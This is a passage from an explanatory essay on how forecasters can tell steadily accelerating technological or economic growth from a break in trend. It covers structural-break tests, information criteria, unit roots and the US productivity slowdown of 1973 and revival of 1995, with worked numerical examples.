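# Can forecasters tell whether technological change is accelerating or has broken its trend?

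## What separates a steady acceleration from a break in trend?

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to a quantity's past values and extending it into the future. People have long used it to forecast technology and the economy, including the price of computing power and output per person, and more recently to forecast the test scores of AI systems. These forecasts depend on interpreting the past correctly, which is harder when a quantity has recently grown faster than it used to. Its growth may have been accelerating gradually for as long as anyone has measured it, or it may have grown at one steady rate until some date and at a faster steady rate since.

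Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, asked whether world economic output had grown exponentially, with an occasional step change in the growth rate, or superexponentially, at a rate that itself keeps rising. The two can be almost impossible to tell apart on past data, yet their projections for 25 years ahead can differ by half or more.

### Levels, rates and breaks

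If batteries store 200 watt-hours per kilogram this year and 210 next year, the level of the measure is 200 this year and its growth rate is 5 per cent a year.

Acceleration here means that the growth rate rises gradually, for example from 5 per cent this year to 5.2 next year and 5.4 the year after. A battery whose capacity grows by exactly 5 per cent every year is not accelerating in this sense, even though it gains 10 watt-hours in the first year and more than 15 in the tenth. Output per person in the United States is a well-known example of a steady growth rate, averaging 1.7 per cent a year since 1820 by Roodman's figures.

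A break is a change in the trend at a particular date, and it can be a jump or a slope change. In a jump, a new chemistry lifts the battery from 200 to 260 in a single year, and then improvement returns to the old 5 per cent a year. The battery stays about 24 per cent better than the old trend would have made it, both next year and in 25 years. In a slope change, the battery improves by 8 per cent a year instead of 5 from some date on, and no single year stands out. Compared with the old trend, the battery is under 3 per cent better after one year, 33 per cent better after ten, and twice as good after 25. Missing a slope change therefore harms a long-range forecast more than missing a jump.

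The size of a jump can also be measured in years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how a research group searched the history of technology for sudden advances, which it calls discontinuities. The group calculates how many years the advance would have taken at the earlier rate, then subtracts the years that actually passed. In its example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new development takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The result depends heavily on the earlier rate. If the measure had been gaining ten units a year, the same 200 units would make a discontinuity of only 15 years. The group's researchers choose the earlier trend by judgement and revise it as data points come in.

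Researchers who evaluate policies make a similar distinction between jumps and slope changes. They use *segmented regression*, which fits one line before a date and another after it. *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies*, a guide with an example from ambulance care, describes separate starting levels and slopes for each side of the date. The equation in *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a paper on learning losses during the COVID-19 school closures, has one coefficient for the step and another for the change in slope. It requires at least two measurements on each side, because a single point has no slope. It also requires the date of the break, which is known for the school closures. A forecaster of technology often has to guess that date from the same data used to judge whether there was a break.

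### Why a bend in a chart proves little

On an ordinary, linear axis, equal distances represent equal amounts, so the step from 10 to 20 is as tall as the step from 90 to 100. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 20 is as tall as the step from 50 to 100.

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every ten years reaches 1,024 after a century. On a linear axis, the first fifty years, when it grows from 1 to 32, occupy the bottom 3 per cent of the chart and look flat. The curve seems to turn upward around year 70. If the chart ends at year 50 instead and is stretched to the same height, the upturn seems to come around year 20. The growth rate did not change in either year. The "knee" depends on where the chart ends, and it will always seem to lie in the fairly recent past. *Why every moment looks like a turning point in exponential growth* makes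 this objection to charts that mark today as the moment when slow growth gives way to fast, since the present is not special even where growth really is exponential.

On a logarithmic axis, the same quantity is a straight line with no knee. A jump appears as a vertical step between parallel lines, a slope change as a kink, and a steady acceleration as a curve that steepens throughout. A real change in the growth rate is therefore still visible. For example, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) plots world output since 10,000 BCE, and the series resembles a hockey stick on a linear axis but still departs badly from a straight line on a logarithmic one. However, measurement error can make a kink and a gentle curve look much alike.

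A logarithmic axis also doesn't settle what to measure. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly constant pace in Elo points, the usual rating of chess players. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. The same programs therefore improved exponentially in strength. Whether chess AI is accelerating depends on which measure is chosen, and there may be no fact about which one is right.

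### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In exponential growth, the amount that a quantity Y gains per year is a fixed fraction g of its present size:

dY/dt = gY, which gives Y = Y₀e^(gt),

where Y₀ is the starting level and t the number of years. The doubling time never changes. At 3 per cent a year it is about 23 years.

Hyperbolic growth adds a feedback from the level to the growth rate:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b), with b above 0.

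Dividing both sides by Y shows what has changed. The growth rate is now aY^b, so it goes up whenever Y does. To solve the equation, gather the terms in Y on one side and integrate:

Y = (Y₀^(−b) − abt)^(−1/b).

The expression in brackets shrinks by the same amount, ab, every year. It reaches zero at t* = Y₀^(−b)/(ab), and since Y is that expression raised to a negative power, Y goes to infinity as t* approaches. If b is 1 and growth starts at 2 per cent a year, Y takes 25 years to double. By then its growth rate has doubled too, so the next doubling takes 12.5 years, the one after that 6.25, and so on, with infinitely many doublings within 50 years. A smaller b only postpones the date. Each doubling takes 1/2^b times as long as the one before, so the doubling times have a finite sum for any b above zero. This is why Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics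 of the world population*, write that an arbitrarily small positive power is enough.

Hyperbolic growth can be mistaken for a break in trend because it curves upward even on a logarithmic axis and can appear to have a sharp bend. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) compares the growth rate of a hyperbola with that of an exponential and finds that the hyperbola's rate rises over the whole range, with no date at which slow growth turned into fast.

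The equation produces the infinity, but hardly anyone expects it to happen, and Ord is not sure that anyone in his field does. He compares hyperbolas with exponentials, which often describe the early part of a process well until it flattens into an S-curve near some limit. Roodman adds that the equation leaves out the time innovations take to spread. With finite steps, the numbers get very large but stay finite. For some measures, though, infinity would be harmless. Ord's example is the average time a machine runs between failures, which becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100 per cent.

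Growth rates can also rise without growth being hyperbolic. Ord considers a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the one after. If the pattern continues, the measure follows e^(0.05t²), which eventually exceeds any exponential but remains finite at every date. "Growth is accelerating" can therefore describe very different futures.

### Three series with nearly the same past

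Suppose three measures start from the same level. Series A accelerates, with its growth rate rising evenly from 2 per cent a year to 4 per cent over 20 years. Series B breaks its trend, growing at 2.5 per cent a year for ten years and at 3.5 per cent after that. Series C grows at 3 per cent throughout.

The table gives each series' growth since the start in log points, which can be added, whereas percentage changes have to be multiplied. A log point is a hundredth of a unit of natural logarithm, which is close to 1 per cent when the change is small. Ten years at 2.5 per cent, compounded continuously, come to 25 log points. Series A's total after t years is 2t + t²/20. The figures from year 20 on are based on the assumption that A's rate keeps rising as before while B's and C's rates stay constant.

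| Year | A: 2%, rising evenly | B: 2.5%, then 3.5% | C: 3% throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.25 | 12.5 | 15 |
| 10 | 25 | 25 | 30 |
| 15 | 41.25 | 42.5 | 45 |
| 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 30 | 105 | 95 | 90 |
| 45 | 191.25 | 147.5 | 135 |

Over the first 20 years, histories A and B differ by at most 1.25 log points, and only in years 5 and 15 do they differ by that much. Their growth rates never differ by more than half a percentage point. If measurements are off by 2 per cent in a typical year, the error is larger than either difference.

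The forecasts, however, diverge. In the ten years after year 20, A grows by a factor of 1.57, B by 1.42 and C by 1.35. Over 25 years the factors are 3.72, 2.40 and 2.12. So A is 11 per cent above B after ten years and 55 per cent above it after 25, while B is only 13 per cent above C after 25 years. In this example, a forecaster who misses the break makes a smaller error than one who notices the faster growth but mistakes the break for an acceleration.

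The 55 per cent gap equals 43.75 log points. At year 20, A is growing at 4 per cent and B at 3.5, and that half-point difference alone would produce 12.5 log points of the gap over 25 years. The other 31.25 come from assuming that A's rate will keep climbing, to 5 per cent in year 30 and 6.5 per cent in year 45. This assumption is only about the future, and data from the first 20 years cannot confirm it.

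Other curves fit the same past. A hyperbola with b at about 1.13 and a starting growth rate of about 2.2 per cent also passes through 25 log points at year ten and 60 at year 20, and stays within about half a log point of A in between. It grows by a factor of 1.80 over the next ten years. It reaches infinity a little before year 41, so it can't be used for a 25-year forecast. Johansen and Sornette ran into this problem with real series, which were short and fluctuated a lot. When they tried to fit a hyperbolic curve directly, many solutions had nearly the same error, and they had to fix the date of infinity before they could estimate the other parameters.

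### What a forecaster has to decide

A forecaster who sees a fast recent stretch has to ask whether the growth rate changed, whether it changed suddenly, and whether the change will last. Past data are much more useful for some of these questions than for others. To show that the rate changed, the forecaster has to rule out C, which is 5 log points above the other two at year ten, and moderately good data would be enough for that. To show that the change was sudden, the forecaster has to distinguish B from A. These differ by at most 1.25 log points, and formal tests need long or very clean series to detect a difference that small.

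Even if the forecaster knows for certain that B is the true history, whether the change will last depends on years that nobody has measured yet. If the 3.5 per cent growth continues, the measure grows by a factor of 2.40 over the next 25 years. If growth falls back to 2.5 per cent in year 20, the measure grows by a factor of 1.87. As a rule of thumb, AI Impacts changes its best guess of future progress after two surprising advances in a row, but not after one.

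World population shows that a curve can keep forecasting well long after the growth rate has begun to fall. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of population estimates and, partly as a joke, calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Their curve forecast the world's population remarkably well until about 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). By then the growth rate had been falling for 25 years, from a peak that Roodman puts at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) notes that the curve gave more than 25 billion people for 2020, while the United Nations' estimate for 2024 is about 8.2 billion.

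## How do statistical tests look for a break?

Two straight lines, one for the years before a date and one for the years after it, nearly always fit a series better than a single line does. This happens even when nothing changed on that date, because the extra line also fits some of the noise. A test for a break therefore sets a threshold for how much better the two lines must fit before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. That threshold depends heavily on whether the forecaster already knew the date. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, writes that in the previous fifteen years econometricians learned to test for a break at an unknown date, to estimate when it happened, and to distinguish a broken trend from a random walk.

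This section illustrates most of the methods with an invented series of 40 yearly values. The values are in natural logarithms, so a straight line means exponential growth. The squared error of a fit is the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. One line fitted to all 40 points has a squared error of 1.00. Two separate lines, one for years 1 to 20 and one for years 21 to 40, have a combined squared error of 0.80.

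### A date fixed in advance

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a known date in 1960. In the manual for Stata's *estat sbknown*, a command that runs it, the coefficients are β up to the break date and β + δ after it, and "no break" means that δ is zero. For a straight line, the coefficients are the starting level and the slope. The test compares the error that the second line removes with the error that remains:

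F = [(S₁ − S₂)/k] / [S₂/(n − 2k)]

Here S₁ is the squared error of one line, S₂ is that of two lines, n is the number of observations and k is the number of coefficients per line. In the example, the second line reduces the squared error by 0.20 using two extra coefficients, or 0.10 per coefficient. Dividing the remaining 0.80 by 36 (40 observations less four coefficients) gives 0.0222. F is therefore 0.10 divided by 0.0222, or 4.5.

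If there were no break, F would average about 1 and exceed 3.26 only 5 per cent of the time. It would reach 4.5 about 1.8 per cent of the time, so by the usual 5 per cent standard the forecaster rejects the single line.

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent from year to year and equally large before and after the date. In the lecture slides *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) prefers the Wald test, which can allow for errors of different sizes. When the errors are equally large, the Wald statistic is k times F, which is 9.0 here. The 5 per cent critical value for a fixed date is about 6.0, so the Wald test also rejects the hypothesis of no break.

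The date has to come from outside the series, for example from a change in the law or the launch of a product. If a forecaster sees a bend in the chart around year 20 and then runs Chow's test for year 20, the 1.8 per cent is wrong, because the forecaster has already looked through all the years and picked the most promising one.

### Searching for the date

Also in 1960, Richard Quandt proposed searching for the break by calculating the statistic for every possible date and taking the largest value. Dates close to either end leave too few points for one of the lines, so Hansen recommends leaving out the first and last 15 per cent of the sample. In the example, that leaves 29 candidate dates, from year 6 to year 34.

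A large value is much less surprising when there are 29 chances to find one. If the 29 tests were independent, the probability that at least one would pass its 5 per cent threshold by chance would be 77 per cent. The tests are far from independent, because moving the break date by a year moves only one data point to the other side of the break, so the true probability is lower, though still well above 5 per cent. For three decades, nobody had worked out the right threshold for general use.

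Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, provided it. The ordinary theory fails because the break date exists only if there was a break. When one line is the truth, the date has no correct value to estimate, and the largest statistic doesn't follow the usual chi-squared distribution. Andrews derived the distribution it does follow and simulated it. Andrews (2003), in a corrigendum to the same paper, replaced the table with more accurate values from 100,000 simulations. For two coefficients, the bars depend on how widely the forecaster searches:

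| Dates searched | 5% bar for the largest Wald statistic |
|---|---|
| One date in the middle | 5.97 |
| Middle 10% of the sample | 8.25 |
| Middle 40% | 10.34 |
| Middle 70% | 11.72 |
| Middle 90% | 12.80 |

Suppose that year 20 gave the largest value in the example. The statistic is still 9.0, but the threshold is now 11.72, and the statistic also falls short of the 10 per cent threshold of 10.00. To reach 11.72, the squared error from the two lines would have to be no more than 0.754, instead of 0.80. A statistic of 9.0 would have been enough if the forecaster had known beforehand that any break fell within the middle tenth of the sample, a window of about four years.

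Even the higher bar can be too low in practice. Hansen tested a seven-coefficient model for forecasting US GDP on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest Wald statistic was 27, just above the 1 per cent bar of 26.72, so Andrews's theory gave a p-value of 0.008. Hansen then simulated many artificial series with the same explanatory variables and similar noise, but coefficients that never changed. The largest statistic reached at least 27 in 10.6 per cent of them. Andrews's bars are correct for very long samples, and roughly 200 quarters were too few for a test that allowed seven coefficients to change.

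The same example shows how loosely a test can date a break. Hansen's best estimate was the last quarter of 1980. One method gave a 90 per cent interval of three years around that date. Another, designed for small and moderate breaks, gave an interval from 1981 to 2011, which excludes his best estimate. He got a much clearer result for the size of the errors, whose variance fell from 14.8 to 4.9 around 1983. The first method dated this change to within about half a year, though the second gave an interval from late 1980 to late 1993.

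Andrews's table assumes that the explanatory variables behave in the same way throughout the sample, but calendar time does not, because it rises every year. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, points out that trending variables change the critical values, so 11.72 is only a rough guide for a line fitted against time. Timothy Vogelsang published tests designed for breaks in a trend in 1997, and Pierre Perron and Tomoyoshi Yabu published another in 2009. A forecaster can also test whether the average yearly growth rate changed. This test uses a constant and no time trend, so it involves only one coefficient, for which the critical value is 8.68. However, each yearly growth rate contains the measurement errors of two years, which can make a modest change in the average harder to detect.

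### Several breaks

A long series may have broken more than once, and a test for a single break can miss those breaks. For example, growth might rise from 2 to 4 per cent for a decade and then return to 2. Splitting the series at any single date leaves a mixture of slow and fast years on at least one side, so average growth before and after that date may hardly differ.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published a general method for finding several breaks in 1998. For a given number of breaks, it chooses the dates that minimise the total squared error of the lines fitted between them. The number of possible combinations grows quickly as breaks are added. With 40 yearly observations, there are 9,139 ways to place three breaks. But all these combinations are made from the same stretches of consecutive years, and there are at most 820 such stretches. A computer can fit a line to each stretch once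 and store its error. It then finds the best single break for every stretch that starts in the first year, uses those results to find the best pair of breaks, and so on. Casini and Perron (2018) explain in *Structural Breaks in Time Series* that searching for more than two breaks therefore takes little extra computing time.

To choose the number of breaks, the forecaster can test one break against none, then two against one, and stop when another break doesn't improve the fit by more than that step's threshold. Casini and Perron warn against following this procedure mechanically, because in several cases it stops too early. In the example of slow, fast and slow growth, it may stop before finding any break. They recommend first testing for no breaks against any number up to a maximum (five is usually enough), and adding breaks one by one only if that test rejects the hypothesis of no breaks.

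For many kinds of model, a forecaster can find the largest break first, fix its date, and then search for the next. Casini and Perron report that this method fails for breaks in a linear trend, where the forecaster has to estimate the dates together. They also note that more data improve the estimate of a break's position as a fraction of the sample's length, but never pin down its exact date.

### Choosing a model by BIC

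The Bayesian information criterion, which Gideon Schwarz introduced in 1978, replaces the sequence of tests with a score for each model. For models of this kind it is

BIC = n ln(S/n) + p ln n,

where S is the squared error and p the number of estimated coefficients. The first term falls as the fit improves. The second is a penalty, and with 40 observations it adds 3.69 for each coefficient. The model with the lowest score wins.

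| Model | Coefficients | Squared error | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 1.00 | −140.2 |
| Two lines, known date | 4 | 0.80 | −141.7 |
| Two lines, estimated date | 5 | 0.80 | −138.0 |

BIC leads to the same conclusions as the tests. The break scores better if the forecaster knew the date, and the single line scores better if the forecaster had to estimate it. Both margins are small. Half the difference between two BIC scores approximates the logarithm of the odds that the data give one model over the other. Those odds are about 2.2 to 1 for the known-date break over the single line, and 2.9 to 1 for the single line over the estimated-date break. The F test's 1.8 per cent looks like stronger evidence for a break than odds of 2.2 to 1, although both are calculated from the same two squared errors.

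When the break date is estimated from 40 observations, BIC favours a break if the two lines leave less than 0.758 of the single line's squared error, close to the 0.754 that Andrews's test requires at the 5 per cent level. In longer series, BIC requires stronger evidence than Andrews's test, because its penalty for three extra coefficients rises from 11.1 with 40 observations to 18.0 with 400, while Andrews's critical value stays at 11.72.

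Counting the break date as one ordinary coefficient is a convention, and statisticians have proposed other criteria designed for breaks. Casini and Perron cite simulations in which Bai and Perron's sequence of tests chose the number of breaks better than standard information criteria did. Errors that persist from one year to the next cause problems for both approaches. If a series lies above its trend line for eight years in a row, those years provide far fewer than eight independent observations, but the formulas above count them as eight.

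### A broken trend or a random walk?

In the extreme case, errors never fade. Suppose a measure grows by 3 per cent a year on average, and a bad year leaves it 5 per cent below its trend. If 80 per cent of any shortfall carries over to the next year, about half a percentage point of the gap remains after ten years. If all of it carries over, the measure stays 5 per cent lower for good and goes on growing from there. It has become a random walk with drift:

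yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + eₜ,

where μ is the average yearly step and eₜ the year's shock. Econometricians call this a unit root, because the share of each shock that carries over is exactly one.

Chance alone can make a random walk look convincingly as if its trend has broken. If its yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, its average growth over one decade differs from that over the next by more than a full point about 46 per cent of the time. A chart of those twenty years would often seem to show a change in slope, even though the rate of drift stayed the same. Whether a series follows a random walk or returns to a fixed line also affects forecasts. A series that returns to a fixed line can be forecast almost as accurately 25 years ahead as ten, provided the line is right and holds. For this random walk, accumulated shocks alone give the 25-year forecast a standard error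 of 15 log points.

A broken trend can also be mistaken for a random walk. Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser examined 14 long US economic series in 1982 and failed to find strong evidence against a random walk in 13 of them. Perron (1989) argued in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* that their tests could not have found such evidence if the trend had broken once. Suppose output moves around a steady trend until a crash lowers the whole trend by a quarter. If a single line is fitted to the whole period, output stays mostly above it before the crash and mostly below it afterward, for decades at a time. Because of this persistence, the test result wrongly suggests that shocks never fade, as in a random walk. Perron proved that the problem remains even with more data.

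He therefore allowed for one break at a date he chose from history. In the Nelson and Plosser data, he allowed a drop in level at the crash of 1929 and could then reject the random walk for 11 of the 14 series. For quarterly US output after the Second World War, he allowed a change in slope at the oil shock of 1973 and again rejected the random walk. On this account, most US series had fluctuated around fixed trends, and only these two events had lasting effects.

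Perron stated that his conclusion depends on treating 1929 and 1973 as events from outside the process that generates ordinary ups and downs. Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews disputed this treatment in 1992. Perron had chosen 1929 knowing what happened to output afterwards, so his bar for evidence, like Chow's, was too low. They ran the test for every date, took the one that gave the strongest evidence against a random walk, and set a correspondingly higher bar. According to Nunes, Newbold and Kuan's *Testing for Unit Roots with Breaks* (1997), Perron had claimed strong evidence against a random walk in a majority of the 13 disputed series, while Zivot and Andrews found it in a minority (at most six). For several series, however, Zivot and Andrews found stronger evidence against a random walk than Perron had.

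Zivot and Andrews allowed a break if the series followed a trend but not if it followed a random walk, although a random walk can also have a single exceptional shock. Nunes and colleagues pointed out this asymmetry and allowed a break in both cases.

Tests on other countries' output also gave mixed results. Banerjee, Lumsdaine and Stock (1992), in *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses*, tested post-war output in seven rich countries, treating the break date as unknown. They could not reject a random walk for five of the countries, including the United States, while Japan's output was consistent with a trend that had shifted. Omay, Gupta and Bonaccolto, in *The US real GNP is trend-stationary after all*, studied quarterly US output from 1875 to 2015. Standard tests could not reject a random walk, but a test that lets the trend bend gradually, along sine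 and cosine waves, rejected it strongly. The conclusion about US output therefore still depends on the shape that the forecaster allows the trend to take.

Perron and Yabu's test doesn't require the forecaster to know beforehand whether shocks last or fade. It estimates the share of each shock that carries over to the next period, and if the estimate is within 1/√n of one, where n is the number of observations, the test sets it to exactly one. The margin therefore shrinks as the sample grows. With 40 observations, the test treats a series as a random walk if the estimate is above 0.84. The forecaster then subtracts the resulting share of the previous value from each value, which removes most of the persistence, and tests the adjusted series for a break. According to Casini and Perron, the threshold for finding a break is then nearly the same for a random walk as for a series that returns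 to its trend. This makes the test a better choice than the plain Chow or Andrews test for most series of technological progress, where nobody knows how long shocks last.

### What else can defeat a single line

These tests test whether the coefficients stayed constant. Coefficients can vary in many ways, so even a convincing rejection of "no break" doesn't establish that there was a break. Andrews shows that his tests have some power against every alternative in which the coefficients vary. When Zivot applied tests of this family to simulated data, they rejected constancy both for a slope that shifted suddenly and for one that followed a random walk.

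Tests for random walks can be misread in a similar way, as the software company Estima warns in the documentation for its statistics program RATS. In its example, the Zivot-Andrews test rejects a random walk for a series that runs from 1902 to 1970, and picks 1940 as the break date. This result suggests only that the series isn't a random walk. It doesn't show that the trend broke in 1940, because the test picks the date least favourable to a random walk, which isn't necessarily the date that best describes the data.

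For forecasting, the most important alternative to a break is a steady acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, a quantity whose growth rate rises by the same amount each year traces a parabola. One straight line fits a parabola badly because it is too low at both ends and too high in the middle. With 40 evenly spaced points, fitting a separate line to each half removes 94 per cent of the squared error that the curvature causes. If the noise is small enough, both the Chow test and the search will therefore reject a single line, and the search will report a break near the middle of the sample even though the trend did not change abruptly there.

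A parabola fits a slope change just as well. Suppose the example series did follow two lines that met between years 20 and 21. The drop from 1.00 to 0.80 then corresponds to a rise in the growth rate of about 2.5 percentage points. A parabola also achieves 94 per cent of that drop, from 1.00 to about 0.812. The difference between the two fits, 0.012, is smaller than the squared error of a typical single observation, 0.022. This is why series A and B in the previous section were so hard to tell apart.

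Comparing the models by BIC, where lower is better, does not help the forecaster identify the break. A parabola has three coefficients and scores −144.8. Two lines that have to meet at a known date also have three coefficients and score −145.4, which is nearly the same. If the forecaster has to estimate the date, it counts as a fourth coefficient and the lines score −141.7. The parabola then has the better score, although the series did break.

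A jump in level is easier to recognise than a change in slope. If the level rises in the middle of the sample and the slope stays the same, the points lie below a single fitted line just before the jump and above it just after. Fitting a parabola instead removes none of this error, because a parabola bends in only one direction. Forecasters can therefore often show from past data that a measure jumped, but they may be unable to tell a change in slope from a smooth acceleration. The change in slope matters more for a forecast 25 years ahead.

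### Scoring forecasts on later data

A broken line and a smooth curve can fit the past equally well, so the forecaster can compare them on data not used to fit either. In an out-of-sample test, the forecaster picks a cut-off date, fits each model to the earlier data, extends it, and measures how far its forecasts are from the later values. The forecaster must use only the earlier data to choose everything about the broken line, including the date of the break. Repeating the test with several cut-offs shows whether one model forecast better only because of the cut-off chosen.

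This approach needs no explicit penalty for extra coefficients, because a coefficient that fits noise in the early years will usually make the later forecasts worse. But the later data are no longer an independent test if a forecaster tries twenty curves and reports the one that forecasts best. That is another search, over curve shapes instead of dates. Forecasts from neighbouring cut-offs also cover many of the same years, so their results should not be counted as separate confirmations.

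Another version tests directly for breaks in the later years. Zivot describes Chow's forecast test, in which the forecaster fits a model to the early data and checks whether its errors on the later data are larger than expected from the earlier noise. This test can work with only a few late observations, which helps because the search tests have little power to detect a break near the end of the sample. Hansen applied a related test to the last three years of his GDP data, comparing the errors in those 12 quarters with the errors in earlier runs of the same length. He tested forecasts from one to eight quarters ahead, and one of the eight p-values was 0.02 while the others were 0.08 or higher. In a version that allows for persistent errors, all eight were above 0.2, and he concluded that the data gave no evidence of a late break.

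Hansen cites work by Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann, who showed that once a forecaster has accepted a break, the best forecast still uses some observations from before it. Those observations pull the estimate towards the old slope, but they also reduce the effect of noise. In simulations, Pesaran and Timmermann's more complicated rules did little better than a simple split, so Hansen recommends using only the years after the break, supplemented by economic judgement.

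Later data can help distinguish a break from steady acceleration. Suppose again that the example series follows two lines that meet in the middle, with growth 2.5 points faster in the second half, and that the forecaster fits both a broken line and a parabola to all 40 years. Within those years, the two fits typically differ by 1.8 log points, while a typical observation deviates from the trend by 15. The parabola is 18 log points higher by year 50 and 46 higher by year 60, about three times the typical deviation.

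However, the forecaster fitted both curves to noisy data, and the fitting error grows as the curves are extended. In year 50, this error gives the parabola's forecast a standard error of about 16 log points and the broken line's about 12, so a single observation that year would do little to show which curve is better. By year 60, the parabola's standard error is about 29 log points. A run of observations between those dates would distinguish the curves better than any one of them, but the forecaster would have to wait for it. If growth changes again after year 40, both forecasts will miss, and the curve that fit the first 40 years less well may have the smaller error.

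## How long does it take to recognise a break?

Ordinary noise can hide a change in slope for years because the effects are small at first. If a measure's growth rises from 2 to 3 per cent a year, the measure is still only about 5 per cent above its old trend after five years. The time it takes to recognise a break depends on the size of the change and the amount of noise, and even more on whether shocks fade or last.

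### Deriving the wait

Suppose the noise is 3 per cent a year and the measure returns to a fixed line after every shock. The forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithms of the n yearly values since the change. The slope of that line estimates the new growth rate, and its standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error, is

s√(12/(n(n² − 1))),

where s is the noise. Each value affects the slope in proportion to its distance from the middle year, and for n consecutive years the squares of those distances add up to n(n² − 1)/12. Another year of data therefore helps twice, because it adds a value and also moves the two ends further apart. After four years the standard error is 1.34 percentage points, which is more than the one-point change itself. After eight years it is 0.46, and the change exceeds two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out chance.

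If the measure is a random walk with drift, the 3 per cent is the size of each year's shock, and no shock ever fades. The best estimate of the growth rate is then the total change since the break divided by n. That total contains n independent shocks, which together have a typical size of s√n, so the standard error of the average is

s/√n.

It is still 1.06 points after eight years and takes 36 years to fall to half a point.

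After these waits, the forecaster has only about an even chance of detecting the change. Estimates scatter around the true rate, so when the true change is exactly two standard errors, the estimated change falls short of the threshold about half the time. For a four-in-five chance of detection, the true change must be about 2.84 standard errors. The table gives the number of yearly observations required, with noise of 3 per cent throughout.

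| Rise in growth | Fixed line, even chance | Fixed line, four in five | Random walk, even chance | Random walk, four in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 13 | 16 | 144 | 291 |
| 1 point | 8 | 10 | 36 | 73 |
| 2 points | 5 | 7 | 9 | 19 |

The table also assumes that the forecaster knows the old growth rate exactly, which greatly shortens the wait for a random walk. If the forecaster has to estimate the old rate from m earlier years, the standard error of the difference between the old and new rates is s√(1/n + 1/m). With 72 years of earlier data, the wait for a one-point change doubles from 36 years to 72. With 36 or fewer years of earlier data, a one-point change never exceeds two standard errors, because the old rate remains too uncertain.

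Finally, the 36-year wait assumes that the forecaster knows when the change happened. Andrews showed that searching for the date raises the threshold for detecting a change. For a change in average growth, his critical value of 8.68 corresponds to 2.95 standard errors instead of two, which lengthens the wait to roughly 78 years.

### The slowdown of 1973 and the revival of 1995

Growth in US labour productivity (output per hour of work) has changed pace often enough to test these formulas. *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (Kahn and Rich, 2006) reports that productivity grew by close to 3 per cent a year from 1948 to 1973, 1.5 per cent a year from then until 1995, and about 3 per cent a year again from 1996. These figures are for businesses outside farming, where output depends less on the weather.

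Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004) point out in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* that growth in a single year typically differs from its average by about as much as the average itself shifted. If those yearly deviations are lasting shocks, the random-walk formula implies that forecasters need four years for an even chance of detecting the shift, and about eight for a four-in-five chance.

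Edge and colleagues (2007) collected economists' past estimates of long-run productivity growth. In 1970 and 1971 the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, put trend productivity growth in the whole economy at 2.8 per cent. It lowered the estimate to 2.4 per cent in 1974, 2.1 in 1977 and 1.5 in 1979. It took academic economists until the late 1970s to reach a consensus that productivity growth had slowed. Kahn and Rich report a widely held view that this delay led policymakers to overestimate the economy's potential, keep interest rates too low and so contribute to double-digit inflation.

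The revival of the 1990s took about five years to show up in forecasts. The table gives the long-run growth rates forecast at the start of each year by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) and the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF).

| Start of year | CBO | CEA | SPF | Updating rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
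| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 2004 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The last column comes from a simple rule that Edge and colleagues compared with the forecasts. It is a Kalman filter, a standard method for separating a moving trend from noise:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (this year's growth − old estimate).

The rule updates the estimate of trend productivity growth by adding 0.115 times the gap between this year's growth and the old estimate. If the old estimate is 1.3 per cent and productivity grows by 4.3 per cent this year, the new estimate is about 1.6 per cent. The weight of 0.115 comes from an earlier study of GDP growth, and it is the best choice if the trend's typical yearly change is about an eighth the size of an ordinary yearly shock. After a lasting change in growth, the estimate moves about halfway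 to the new rate in six years and 90 per cent of the way in 19. Despite this lag, the rule's estimates followed the professional forecasts closely, including their dips in 1997 and 2002.

A larger weight would have picked up the 1973 slowdown sooner. With a weight of 0.22, the estimate drops from 2.8 per cent in early 1974 to 1.3 a year later. But it had already dropped to 1.9 in 1971, when there was no slowdown, and it had risen back to 1.9 by 1977. The forecasters therefore had a reason to be cautious, although the data hardly show how cautious they should have been. Estimates of the weight are so uncertain that one earlier study's 90 per cent interval includes zero, which would mean that the trend never changes.

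Even with decades of hindsight, the evidence for a break was mixed. Edge and colleagues tested productivity growth from 1948 to 2003 for a single break at an unknown date. The p-value was about 0.10 for businesses outside farming and about 0.01 for businesses including farms. But a test for one break is poorly suited to this history, because growth slowed and then recovered.

### Revisions and the end of the series

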